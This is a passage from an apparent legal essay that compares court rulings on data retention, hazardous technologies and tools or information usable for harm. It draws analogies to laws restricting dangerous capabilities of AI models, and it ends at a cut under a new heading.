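The case that loosened the scheme also came from France. Copyright holders' organisations collected the IP addresses of people who shared films and music illegally. A public authority then known as Hadopi asked internet providers for the names behind the addresses, sent warnings, and could refer the worst cases to prosecutors. Illegal file-sharing is hardly a serious crime, so under the 2020 judgment it could not justify storing everyone's IP addresses.

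In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), all the judges of the CJEU sat together, which is very rare, and held that storing IP addresses need not be a serious interference. The seriousness depends on what the stored data can reveal, and an IP address becomes revealing when someone combines it with other records, for instance to follow a person from one website to the next. The court therefore allows the storage if a "genuinely watertight separation" prevents anyone from combining addresses, names and other traffic data while they are in storage. Officials may use an address only to identify its holder. If the same person offends repeatedly, a court or independent body must approve before officials link the name to the titles of the shared works. An independent body must also audit the system regularly.

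The German conditions of 2010 mostly concern who may access the stored data and for what reason. The 2024 ruling adds a way to store the data so that even someone who gains access learns less from it. AI developers face a similar choice between restricting who can use a dangerous ability and trying to remove it from the model. In the retention cases, making the stored data less revealing changed the legal classification of the storage, so a far less important purpose was enough to justify it.

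That works only if internet providers actually keep the data separate. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, criticised the ruling in *CJEU saved the HADOPI*. It thinks providers probably don't already separate their data as the court requires, and it fears that governments will welcome the permission to retain data but ignore the separation requirement.

### Proposals in 2026

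Advocate General Maciej Szpunar would extend the 2024 reasoning much further. Advocates General propose solutions to the CJEU's judges, who need not follow them. The CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law of 2022. In his view, states could require the general storage of all traffic and location data if companies kept the categories strictly apart throughout the storage period, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a user's private life. He considers that the Belgian law would still fail because it requires no real separation and sometimes lets companies decide which data they need to keep and for how long.

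If the judges agree, technical design could make lawful the kind of retention that *Tele2* ruled out. But it is unclear whether storing records separately can protect privacy for location data as it does for IP addresses. A single IP address reveals little about its user, whereas a phone's movements over a month show where its owner sleeps, works and prays, even without other records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had already warned that the 2024 ruling cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

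The European Commission has been preparing new EU rules to replace the directive. *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament by González Vidal and Mildebrath, reports that most member states support common rules or are open to them. But fifteen governments told the Council of the EU in 2025 that the targeted retention the CJEU prefers was insufficient, and Estonia called it technically impractical. The Commission had suggested that it might present a proposal by the end of June 2026, but the briefing describes the prospects as more uncertain because at least one influential member state has reservations.

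Germany's previous government favoured freezing existing records once a suspicion arose, but the present cabinet has adopted a narrower plan, a bill that would make internet access providers store IP addresses for three months. The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a hearing of the parliament's legal affairs committee on 7 October 2026. The basic idea fits both courts' rulings, which treat IP addresses more leniently than other traffic data. Whether the law would survive a challenge depends on its details. For instance, Germany would need the strict separation that the CJEU demanded in 2024 to use the addresses against minor offences.

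### A burden before any abuse

In all these cases the state was trying to prevent or solve crimes, and judges limited how far it could go. But the judges did not wait for harm either. They treated the stored data as a burden on people's rights because of what someone could do with it.

In 2014 the CJEU held that retaining data interferes with privacy even if the data are not sensitive and no one has been inconvenienced. By 2020 it had added that this is true even if no one later uses the data. The court reasoned that storage alone does damage because people who know a record exists may communicate less freely, especially whistleblowers and people consulting a lawyer, and because a large store of revealing data carries a risk of abuse and unlawful access. It inferred both from the amount and nature of the data, without requiring evidence that a particular company had leaked anything.

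The courts accepted weak evidence that retention affects how people communicate. In 2014 the CJEU called such an effect merely "not inconceivable", although it decided the case on privacy. The Federal Constitutional Court had refused to let an equally slight possibility of an attack justify the search for sleepers. The two positions are compatible. A possible effect on people's rights can be enough to make a court examine a measure, which the state can then still justify, whereas the possible attack was supposed to be the justification.

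The European Court of Human Rights had drawn this distinction long before. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities secretly open letters and listen to telephone calls. The government told the court that it had never put any of them under surveillance. The judges still let the case proceed, because the law's mere existence burdened everyone who used the post or the telephone with a "menace of surveillance". They then unanimously upheld the law because its safeguards were adequate. It required facts that suggested a serious offence, limited each order to three months at a time, and provided for independent supervision.

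The US Supreme Court took the opposite view of a similar complaint in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They often spoke to likely targets, and some had begun travelling abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by phone. The court held, by five votes to four, that they could not sue. A future injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a chain of assumptions about whom the government would target, which legal power it would use and whether it would succeed. The travel costs did not count either, because the claimants had chosen to spend the money out of fear. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense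 tells us will happen.

*Clapper* conflicts directly with *Klass*, but less clearly with the retention rulings. The claimants in *Clapper* could not show that the government had any of their communications, whereas under a retention law every customer knows that the company is storing records. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let the American Civil Liberties Union sue over the bulk collection of American telephone records because the government had collected the organisation's own records. *Clapper* also concerns only who may sue. Someone who fears what others might do with an AI model would struggle to sue in an American federal court, but Congress could still pass a law against the risk.

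A government defending a capability-threshold rule could use the European rulings to argue that a capability can do damage before anyone misuses it. But in those cases the state had ordered the data to be stored and had to justify the storage to the people whose data it was. Under a capability-threshold rule, the state has to justify restricting a capability that a private developer created.

A closer parallel in EU law is the directive on electronic privacy, which governs most of these cases. It forbids anyone but users to store traffic data without the users' consent, apart from limited exceptions such as billing. This restricts private companies, even those that have never misused a record. The CJEU treats the ban as the rule and retention as an exception that must be justified.

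The German case of 2010 also shows that a court may treat a company differently from its customers. One complainant, a company, argued that the retention law violated its freedom to carry on its business as well as the privacy of telecommunications. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on privacy grounds but rejected the business argument. A developer that objected to testing its models or adding safeguards because of the burden on its business would be making a similar argument to the one the court rejected.

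## Hazardous technologies: restrictions when the risk is uncertain

German courts require facts about a person before the police may act against them. Courts give legislators much more freedom to regulate hazardous technology, where the burden falls on the company or laboratory that creates the hazard. But courts disagree about how much evidence a restriction needs when scientists do not yet know how dangerous the technology is.

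### The reactor at Kalkar

A fast-breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium. In December 1972 German authorities granted a first partial permit to build one at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology made necessary, but it contained no specific criteria for breeders. In August 1977 the state's higher administrative court, in Münster, found the Act unconstitutional as far as it allowed breeders. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of that decision, the court judged that the Act breached the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy.

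The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges agreed that parliament, not a ministry or licensing office alone, must make the basic decision on nuclear energy, because its use deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had done so by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors. Parliament did not also have to declare that it accepted their particular risks.

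Parliament could also leave the safety standards open. The court compared three ways of drafting them. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules. Judges can establish these by asking what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which keeps up better but is harder for a court to determine. The Atomic Energy Act went furthest and referred to existing scientific knowledge, so that the required precautions would change as research advanced. The court thought rigid rules in the statute would have made reactors less safe.

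The farm's owner still faced some chance of an accident. The Act permitted a licence even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, and the court accepted this. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the potential consequences, the lower it had to be. Citizens have to bear the residual risk, which the court attributed to the limits of human knowledge. A constitutional requirement of certainty would rule out almost every technology that the state licenses.

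The judges declined to predict whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, because they knew of no legal criteria for such a forecast. They left it to parliament and the government, which would have to reconsider if the feared dangers became more probable. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the reactor, recounts that the builders finished the plant in 1985 but could not get an operating licence because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear energy. They abandoned the project in March 1991.

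In the Kalkar case, parliament had allowed a risky technology and a neighbour wanted more protection. If parliament may accept an uncertain risk, it can presumably also refuse one. But a refusal burdens businesses and researchers, who also have rights. The court considered those rights in detail in 2010, in a case about genetically modified crops.

### Duties on growers of modified crops

The government of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down four parts of the federal Genetic Engineering Act, arguing that they would make field research very difficult and would in effect keep farmers from using the technology. The court upheld all four (*Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010*, 2010).

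The first part determined what the Act covered. If pollen from an approved field trial fertilised a neighbour's maize, the offspring counted as genetically modified. Anyone who then supplied the mixed harvest needed an authorisation, even if the mixing was accidental or technically unavoidable.

The second part set up a public register. Farmers had to notify a federal office at least three months before sowing an approved modified crop, and researchers had to do so at least three working days before an experimental release. Anyone could look up the organism and the plot online. The office gave out the farmer's name and address only to people who could show a justified interest.

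Under the third part, anyone working with approved modified products had to take precautions against substantial harm to health, the environment and neighbouring farms. They had to have suitable knowledge and equipment and follow good professional practice, such as preventing their crops from cross-pollinating with those in nearby fields.

The fourth part made growers liable to their neighbours. If stray pollen kept an organic farmer from selling a harvest as organic, the farmer could claim compensation even from a grower who had followed every rule. If several growers might have caused the damage, each could be liable for all of it.

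The court agreed that these duties interfered considerably with occupational freedom, the right to choose and practise a trade. It then applied the proportionality test and found the aims weighty, since the Act protected health, the environment, and the property and trades of other farmers. On necessity, Saxony-Anhalt objected that an approved crop had already passed a safety assessment. The judges replied that an approval is a forecast and cannot exclude harm that nobody foresaw. They acknowledged, without objecting, that the duty to take precautions let officials step in earlier than police law would.

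They also considered a compensation fund as a milder alternative to liability. The seed industry had refused to pay into a voluntary fund. A publicly funded one would have shifted the cost of contamination to taxpayers and given growers less reason to avoid it.

Opponents of genetic engineering had destroyed fields and could now use the online register to find more. The court answered that the attacks had begun before the register existed and that the police were responsible for dealing with them. It considered publication a serious interference with the growers' privacy, but less serious because they had prompted it by choosing to do something that could affect other people's land. Unlike the growers, the men whose records the police searched for sleepers in 2001 had done nothing to prompt the interference.

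Research freedom was harder to limit because the Basic Law guarantees it without listing any grounds for restriction, so only other interests that the constitution protects can justify one. The court held that the guarantee covers university field trials, even though living organisms may spread from them. It also recognized that liability can influence which questions researchers ask and how they design their experiments. If an organism was not yet approved for sale, a barely detectable trace on a neighbour's land could be enough for a claim.

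The judges stressed that such research serves the public, partly by showing which organisms are safe. But they reasoned that experiments may also carry the greatest risk, because nobody may yet know how the organism works or what harm it could do, and it may be impossible to retrieve once it escapes. The legislature was therefore free to hold researchers to the same strict liability as commercial growers.

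### How missing knowledge widened the legislature's choice

In the sky lantern case, the authorities could point to a list of fires. Nobody had a similar list of harms from modified crops, but that uncertainty strengthened the legislature's case for restrictions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), a press summary of the judgment, explains why. Genetic engineering changes the basic structures of life, and it is difficult or impossible to reverse the consequences or stop released material from spreading. Scientists had not settled its long-term effects. The court held that the legislature has a particular duty of care in that situation, which includes a constitutional duty to protect natural resources for future generations.

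The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Because of this uncertainty, the legislature could assume that all modified organisms carry a "base risk" without empirical proof that they or their offspring were dangerous. The judges also gave the legislature broad discretion because society and scientists were still debating the technology.

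The court was stricter in 1958, when Bavaria defended a limit on the number of pharmacies by predicting that unrestricted competition would endanger public health. The judges rejected the prediction because too few facts supported it. In *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, a critique of the 2010 judgment, the legal scholar Bickenbach argues that the court has since abandoned such strict demands and now defers too readily to the legislature's forecasts.

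His main objection is that the law hinders research. Only experiments can show whether the fear of modified crops is justified, and by making them risky for researchers, the law prolongs the ignorance that supposedly justifies it. He contrasts modified crops with nuclear material, whose harmful effects scientists have studied thoroughly. He thinks lawmakers should have capped researchers' liability or let a fund cover it. He also finds the idea of a base risk obscure, since it fits neither the usual legal concept of risk nor that of residual risk.

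This criticism is persuasive against the liability rule, because a university cannot easily plan for claims of unlimited size. It is much weaker against a duty to test a product, because testing produces the missing knowledge.

The outcome also depended on the Act having restricted modified crops rather than banning them. One of its stated purposes was to promote the technology, and it generally permitted growers to use approved organisms, though they had to prevent contamination as far as possible and otherwise keep it to a minimum. The court said that requiring absolutely certain precautions could amount to a ban, and that officials may require only what is necessary and reasonable in the individual case. Growers could reduce the burden by agreeing different sowing times with their neighbours, or by asking them to waive protection that served only the neighbours' economic interests.

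The judgment therefore supports a ban less strongly than it supports duties of care. Bickenbach thinks unlimited liability deterred growers so strongly that the law worked like a ban. This claim is hard to test because commercial growers played only a small role in Germany and the national farmers' association was already advising its members against modified crops.

Legislators can also use their discretion to relax a rule, in which case supporters of precaution complain about missing evidence. EU rules on newer breeding techniques treat some modified plants as equivalent to conventional ones if their genetic changes meet certain molecular criteria. GGSC's *Gutachten zu NGT Verordnung und Vorsorgeprinzip* (2026) argues that nobody has shown scientifically that these plants pose a negligible risk. Germany's organic food association, which has an interest in strict rules, published this legal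 opinion.

### Conjecture and evidence in EU law

The leading EU case concerned the complete withdrawal of the antibiotic virginiamycin from the market. Farmers used to add small amounts of it to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Denmark banned the practice in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, whose treatment might depend on a closely related drug. That December the Council, which represents member state governments, withdrew the EU authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed.

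Pfizer, the only manufacturer of virginiamycin, sued and asked for the ban to be suspended while the case was pending. A judge refused in 1999 because nobody could rule out that the use in feed increased resistance in human medicine, and the consequences for public health would be very serious, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The final judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), came three years later from the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, now called the General Court. The court rejected all of Pfizer's complaints, which UNEP, the UN's environment programme, summarises as errors in assessing and managing the risk, misuse of the precautionary principle, inadequate reasons and disappointed legitimate expectations.

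The judges held that the EU may restrict a product if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the risk, even if they do not prove that the risk exists or how serious it is. The EU therefore did not have to wait for patients to fall ill. But it may not restrict a product because of a hypothetical risk, which the court describes as "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (English text quoted in the case note *Precautionary Principle*). It also could not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that a feed additive is completely harmless.

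The dispute was mainly about what counts as adequate support, because the EU's own expert committee had examined the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health. The court held that politicians may depart from such advice because they, unlike the experts, answer to the public, but that they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they reject. The court found it sufficient that the Council had relied on reports from several national and international bodies, parts of the committee's own analysis, and a new Danish experiment in live rats suggesting that bacteria could pass on resistance in the gut.

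It also distinguished the scientists' task of assessing how likely and serious the harm is from the political institutions' task of deciding how much risk society should accept. Judges intervene only if the institutions have made a manifest error or exceeded their powers.

The German court had let the legislature assume a risk common to a whole technology, whereas the EU court wanted data on the particular substance. The two positions are closer than they look, because the German law imposed duties while the Council took a product off the market. Still, the ban was easier to defend than many others would be, because farmers could raise animals without the additive, though at a higher cost, and the regulation required the EU to re-examine the ban within two years.

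Under the *Pfizer* test, an experiment showing that novices do markedly better at a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help would count as scientific support, even if no attack had followed. A fear that some future model might be dangerous in a way nobody can describe would be conjecture.

### Courts that asked for more

The US Supreme Court required stronger evidence in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, a component of petrol that can cause leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. Its evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than ten. But OSHA assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe, so it set the limit at the lowest level that industry could technically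 and economically achieve.

The court struck down the limit by five votes to four. In the leading opinion, Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, reasoned that the statute required workplaces to be safe but not free of all risk. OSHA therefore first had to find that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour kills one person in a thousand. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line.

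OSHA had to show that the risk was more likely than not to be significant. It did not have to show that any given worker would probably fall ill, since even a risk of one in a thousand could be significant. It could use cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty, but it could not simply assume that a risk known at high doses was also significant at low ones.

Justice Marshall objected in his dissent that the agency had studied the evidence and found that nobody could yet calculate the risk at low doses. He argued that making it wait for a calculation would place the burden of the uncertainty on workers. Later events partly support both sides. OSHA produced the estimates and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987. It calculated that a working lifetime at the old limit of ten parts per million would cause about 95 additional leukaemia deaths per thousand workers,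 compared with about ten at the new limit. So the risk could be calculated, and at the old limit it was far above Stevens's one in a thousand. But workers had waited nine years since OSHA first issued the lower limit.

*Benzene* interprets a statute, so Congress can let an agency act on weaker evidence. Stevens warned, however, that if the law allowed OSHA to impose enormous costs for any conceivable risk, Congress might have delegated more power than the Constitution permits. Justice Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought Congress had done so. As in *Kalkar*, the concern was that elected representatives should make the basic decision about risk, though the German judges were satisfied with much less guidance from parliament.

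India's Supreme Court asked for evidence of damage in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020). In April 2018 the central bank had ordered the banks and other institutions it supervised to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrencies, and gave them three months to end existing relationships. Trading remained legal, but exchanges could hardly operate if their customers could not deposit or withdraw rupees.

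The three judges accepted that the central bank may act before harm occurs and that it had good reasons to worry about cryptocurrencies. They still struck down the order as a disproportionate restriction on the right to carry on a business. The central bank had been warning the public about cryptocurrencies since 2013, but it could not show that dealing with the exchanges had harmed any institution it supervised, and it had not seriously considered milder measures. The government had not decided whether to ban cryptocurrencies, since its committees had proposed both regulation and prohibition.

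Taken literally, a requirement to show past damage would defeat most preventive laws. It made sense in the Indian case because banks had served the exchanges for years under the central bank's supervision, so any damage should have been visible. A regulator that restricts a model before its release has no comparable record to examine. The ruling becomes relevant once similar models have been widely used for some time, because a government would then have to explain why the expected harm has not appeared.

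### Bans, permits and compensation

Some legislatures have gone beyond imposing duties and banned a technology outright. In July 2011 France banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas, in which a company pumps fluid into rock at high pressure to release the fuel. The law also cancelled exploration permits for projects that used the method. Schuepbach Energy, an American company that lost two permits, challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, the French court that reviews statutes.

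The court upheld the ban in October 2013, in decision 2013-346 QPC. Schuepbach pointed out that companies drilling for geothermal heat could still fracture rock with pressurised water. The judges replied that geothermal projects differ in the number of wells, the type of rock and the substances added to the water, so parliament could treat them differently. They also accepted that the ban restricted the freedom to do business, but found that it protected the environment and was not disproportionate given the state of knowledge and technology at the time.

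Schuepbach also argued that the ban breached the precautionary principle because it had no end date. France's constitutional Charter for the Environment requires authorities facing an uncertain but grave risk to take provisional and proportionate measures. The judges dismissed the argument as irrelevant to a permanent ban. Parliament could therefore prohibit the method under its ordinary power to protect the environment, without meeting the conditions for precautionary measures.

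The court also rejected the company's property claim. The state grants exploration permits for a limited time and under conditions, and the court did not regard them as property. A firm that has already built something has a stronger claim, as the German nuclear phase-out shows.

In 2002 Germany decided to end nuclear power and gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. In December 2010 a new government increased these amounts, enough for an average of about twelve more years of operation per plant. Three months later a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and the German parliament cancelled the extension and set a final shutdown date for each plant. Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

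In *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let parliament treat the Fukushima accident as an occasion to speed up the nuclear phase-out, although German reactors had not become more dangerous and nobody had learned anything new about their risks. The court explains in its press release on the judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), that the assessment of a high-risk technology depends heavily on politics and on whether the public accepts the possible damage. Parliament can therefore take into account an event that only makes people more aware of a known risk. The court did not decide how far changed political values or public fear can support such severe measures in general.

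This goes beyond *Pfizer*, where the EU needed scientific support for the risk. But in Germany, nobody doubted that a reactor accident was possible or that it could be catastrophic. The dispute was about whether to keep accepting a known residual risk, and the court treats that as a political choice.

The companies called the shutdown an expropriation, for which the constitution requires compensation. The court disagreed because the state had not acquired the plants or given them to anyone else. But it held that laws taking away the use of property without transferring it must meet stricter standards of proportionality, and that the legislature must consider whether fairness requires compensation or a transition period.

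It then distinguished between the companies' losses. They could not claim for the cancelled twelve-year extension itself, which had been given to them for political reasons only a few months earlier. But two of the companies were entitled to some settlement because they could no longer use up large parts of their 2002 electricity allowances, which had been part of a compromise to make the original phase-out bearable. Companies that had invested in their plants between 8 December 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium, were also entitled to some settlement, because the state itself had encouraged them to rely on the extension.

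Clean Energy Wire, an energy news service, reported at the time that the utilities were claiming about 19 billion euros. Parliament had until June 2018 to amend the law. The Federal Constitutional Court found in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that Parliament had still not done so properly. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about 2.4 billion euros.

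The two cases suggest that a developer that had only planned to release a model would have little claim to compensation if a law stopped it. Its claim would be stronger if it had spent heavily because a recent statute expressly allowed the release, and parliament then suddenly banned it.

### The end of the world as an argument

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at very high energies. A German citizen feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that could grow and destroy the Earth. She went as far as the Federal Constitutional Court to try to make the German government use its influence in CERN, the international organisation that runs the collider, to stop the experiments.

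A chamber of three judges refused to admit her complaint in February 2010. The state's duty to protect life can extend to scientific experiments, but she had not coherently explained how these could cause the disaster. Physicists had examined the possibility and ruled it out, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The judges held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that someone who disputes the prevailing scientific view must engage with the arguments for it.

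The judges reasoned that the size of the feared harm could not make up for the missing explanation, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by predicting a terrible enough outcome. Here too, the court declined to assess the risk simply by multiplying probability by damage.

Nine months later, a different senate of the same court let parliament regulate genetically modified crops without empirical proof that they were dangerous. The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because the complainant in the earlier case wanted judges to force the government to act against its own assessment, whereas here the judges only had to check an assessment parliament had already made. The evidence also differed. Nobody knew whether modified crops would do lasting damage, but the spread of their pollen was undisputed.

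## Code, tools and knowledge that can be used for harm

A hacking program or a set of instructions usually does damage only when somebody decides to use it that way, whereas a reactor or a modified crop can do damage by accident. The person who wrote the program or instructions may also have had a constitutional right to share them. Courts therefore have to decide how far makers are responsible for other people's misuse, and whether a law against a tool is in effect a law against speech. The leading German order is about responsibility, while most of the American cases are about speech.

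### Tools made for crime

In August 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare a computer break-in or the interception of data by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison. Security specialists feared that the law covered their everyday tools, and three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that attacked its clients' networks, with their consent, to find weaknesses. Another was a professor in Berlin who gave students programs such as nmap, which collects information about a computer and is often run by hackers before an attack. The professor had heard that a few students misused these programs. The third only used nmap and similar Linux software.

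Three judges of the court (BVerfG) refused to admit the complaints because the offence covered none of this. According to the BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the offence applies to a program only if somebody developed or altered it in order to commit these crimes and that intention shows outwardly. The intention might show in the program's design or in advertising that clearly aims at illegal uses. The offence does not cover a program just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime.

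The judges relied on the ordinary meaning of "purpose" and on a comparison with the law against forging money. That law refers to equipment "suitable" for forgery, and even there legal commentators exclude a good colour copier because it has other uses. For hacking tools, parliament chose the narrower word "purpose", and its legal committee explained that suitability alone would not make anyone punishable. The Basic Law forbids courts to punish people beyond the wording of a statute, so the judges considered it unconstitutional to read "purpose" as "suitability".

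The security company also collected malware from anonymous hacker forums, which was probably written to break into computers. The offence could cover this malware, but the company's staff were not preparing a crime, because the clients had agreed to the attacks.

The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, had told the court that programs have no definite purpose, since intruders and security testers use the same attack software. The order partly answers this objection by looking at the developer's intention. But as a result, the offence does not cover someone who builds a very dangerous tool for lawful uses.

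General-purpose AI models are tools of this kind. A model that excels at finding flaws in software would fall outside the offence, while a version retrained and advertised for break-ins would probably fall within it. A capability-threshold rule, by contrast, applies because a model is suitable for harmful use, a test the judges refused to read into this criminal law. The order does not rule out such legislation, because it only interprets the statute parliament had passed. If parliament explicitly made suitability the test, the court would have to decide whether the restriction was proportionate.

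### Advocacy and instructions

In the United States, the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The best-known rule on speech that might lead to violence comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he spoke at a rally of possible revenge against the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

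The imminence requirement in Brandenburg v. Ohio resembles the "present danger" standard that German police law once set for computerised screening. Hardly any latent capability would meet it. If a court applied Brandenburg to an AI model's explanation of how to grow a pathogen, the government could not restrict the explanation until somebody was about to act on it.

Brandenburg had urged people to act but had not taught them how. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered three people after studying a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the First Amendment does not protect detailed help that someone intentionally gives to criminals. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. The publisher of a chemistry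 textbook with similar information would have a much stronger defense because, as in the German order, intention mattered more than usefulness for crime.

### Stopping publication in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The government persuaded lower courts to halt publication temporarily, but the Supreme Court voted six to three against keeping the ban in place. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) concludes from this and earlier cases that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional.

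The justices disagreed about what could overcome the presumption. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. Judges often cite this standard, and a forecast of what an unknown reader may do one day would rarely meet it. Stewart and White also stressed that Congress had not authorised such bans.

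Eight years later, the government did have a statute when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. But the Atomic Energy Act restricted data on nuclear weapon design and let the government ask a court to stop its release.

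In March 1979 the trial judge, Robert Warren, banned publication of the article's technical parts. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it could help a country with that industry build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war that left nobody alive to enjoy any freedom.

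This is close to the reasoning that German judges rejected in the sleeper and collider cases, since the enormous possible harm made up for a doubtful forecast. No higher court reviewed the ruling. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information, the government gave up the case, and the magazine printed the article. The ruling therefore has little authority as a precedent. The case also shows how hard it is to suppress knowledge that other people can work out. A trained AI model is harder to reproduce than Morland's article because training takes large amounts of computing power, but a ban on one company's model achieves less once a rival releases an equally capable one.

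### Code as speech

Software differs from an article because a computer can run it. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software much like weapons and required a licence to put it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rules so that he could publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The majority compared source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules, and the opinion is not binding precedent.

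Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But as Atkinson and colleagues explain, it chose intermediate scrutiny because the rules concerned what the code does and not the ideas it expresses.

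The most important case for dangerous capabilities is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned DeCSS, a 1999 program that could unlock encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley posted the program on the website of his hacker magazine, although the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to supply such tools. The Second Circuit, in New York, accepted that code is speech but upheld an order to take the program down. The Act applied to DeCSS because it could unlock films, regardless of what it might also teach a programmer. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it.

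The studios did not have to prove that anyone had used Corley's copy to pirate a film. But the Act covers only tools designed primarily to break protections, tools with little other commercial use, and tools marketed for breaking protections. The German law has similar limits, and neither law would cover a versatile program merely because it is useful to criminals.

In *Corley*, the judges also reasoned that code needs very little human involvement to take effect, since one click runs it. A reader of instructions must understand them, decide to act and carry them out. An AI model can produce both code and instructions. *Corley* is a close precedent for a model that writes and runs an attack on a computer network, but a model's explanation of a laboratory procedure looks much more like Morland's article.

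### A restriction on what TikTok could do

The Supreme Court has since upheld a law against a latent capability in a case about TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million users in the United States. TikTok's ultimate parent, ByteDance, was a private company with operations in China. In April 2024 Congress made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless the app passed out of Chinese control. Officials had spent much of 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance but decided its proposal was inadequate.

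In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law on who controls TikTok, without a dissent. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law but did not decide whether it did. Control of a company is not itself speech, but shutting down the app would burden everyone who used it to speak. Justice Sotomayor thought the amendment clearly applied, since TikTok selects and arranges material much as a publisher does.

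The level of scrutiny depended on whether the law targeted particular content. The court found that it did not, because the law applied to TikTok due to foreign control, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. The government's main reason for the law, that China might collect sensitive data on Americans, was also unrelated to content. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The lower court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

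The government's second reason was that China might secretly change which videos Americans see. This reason is harder to separate from content. The justices avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed their refusal to endorse the manipulation argument, since newspapers also make hidden choices about which stories to tell. He had serious doubts that the law was neutral about content, but voted to uphold it.

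#### Evidence of something that had not happened

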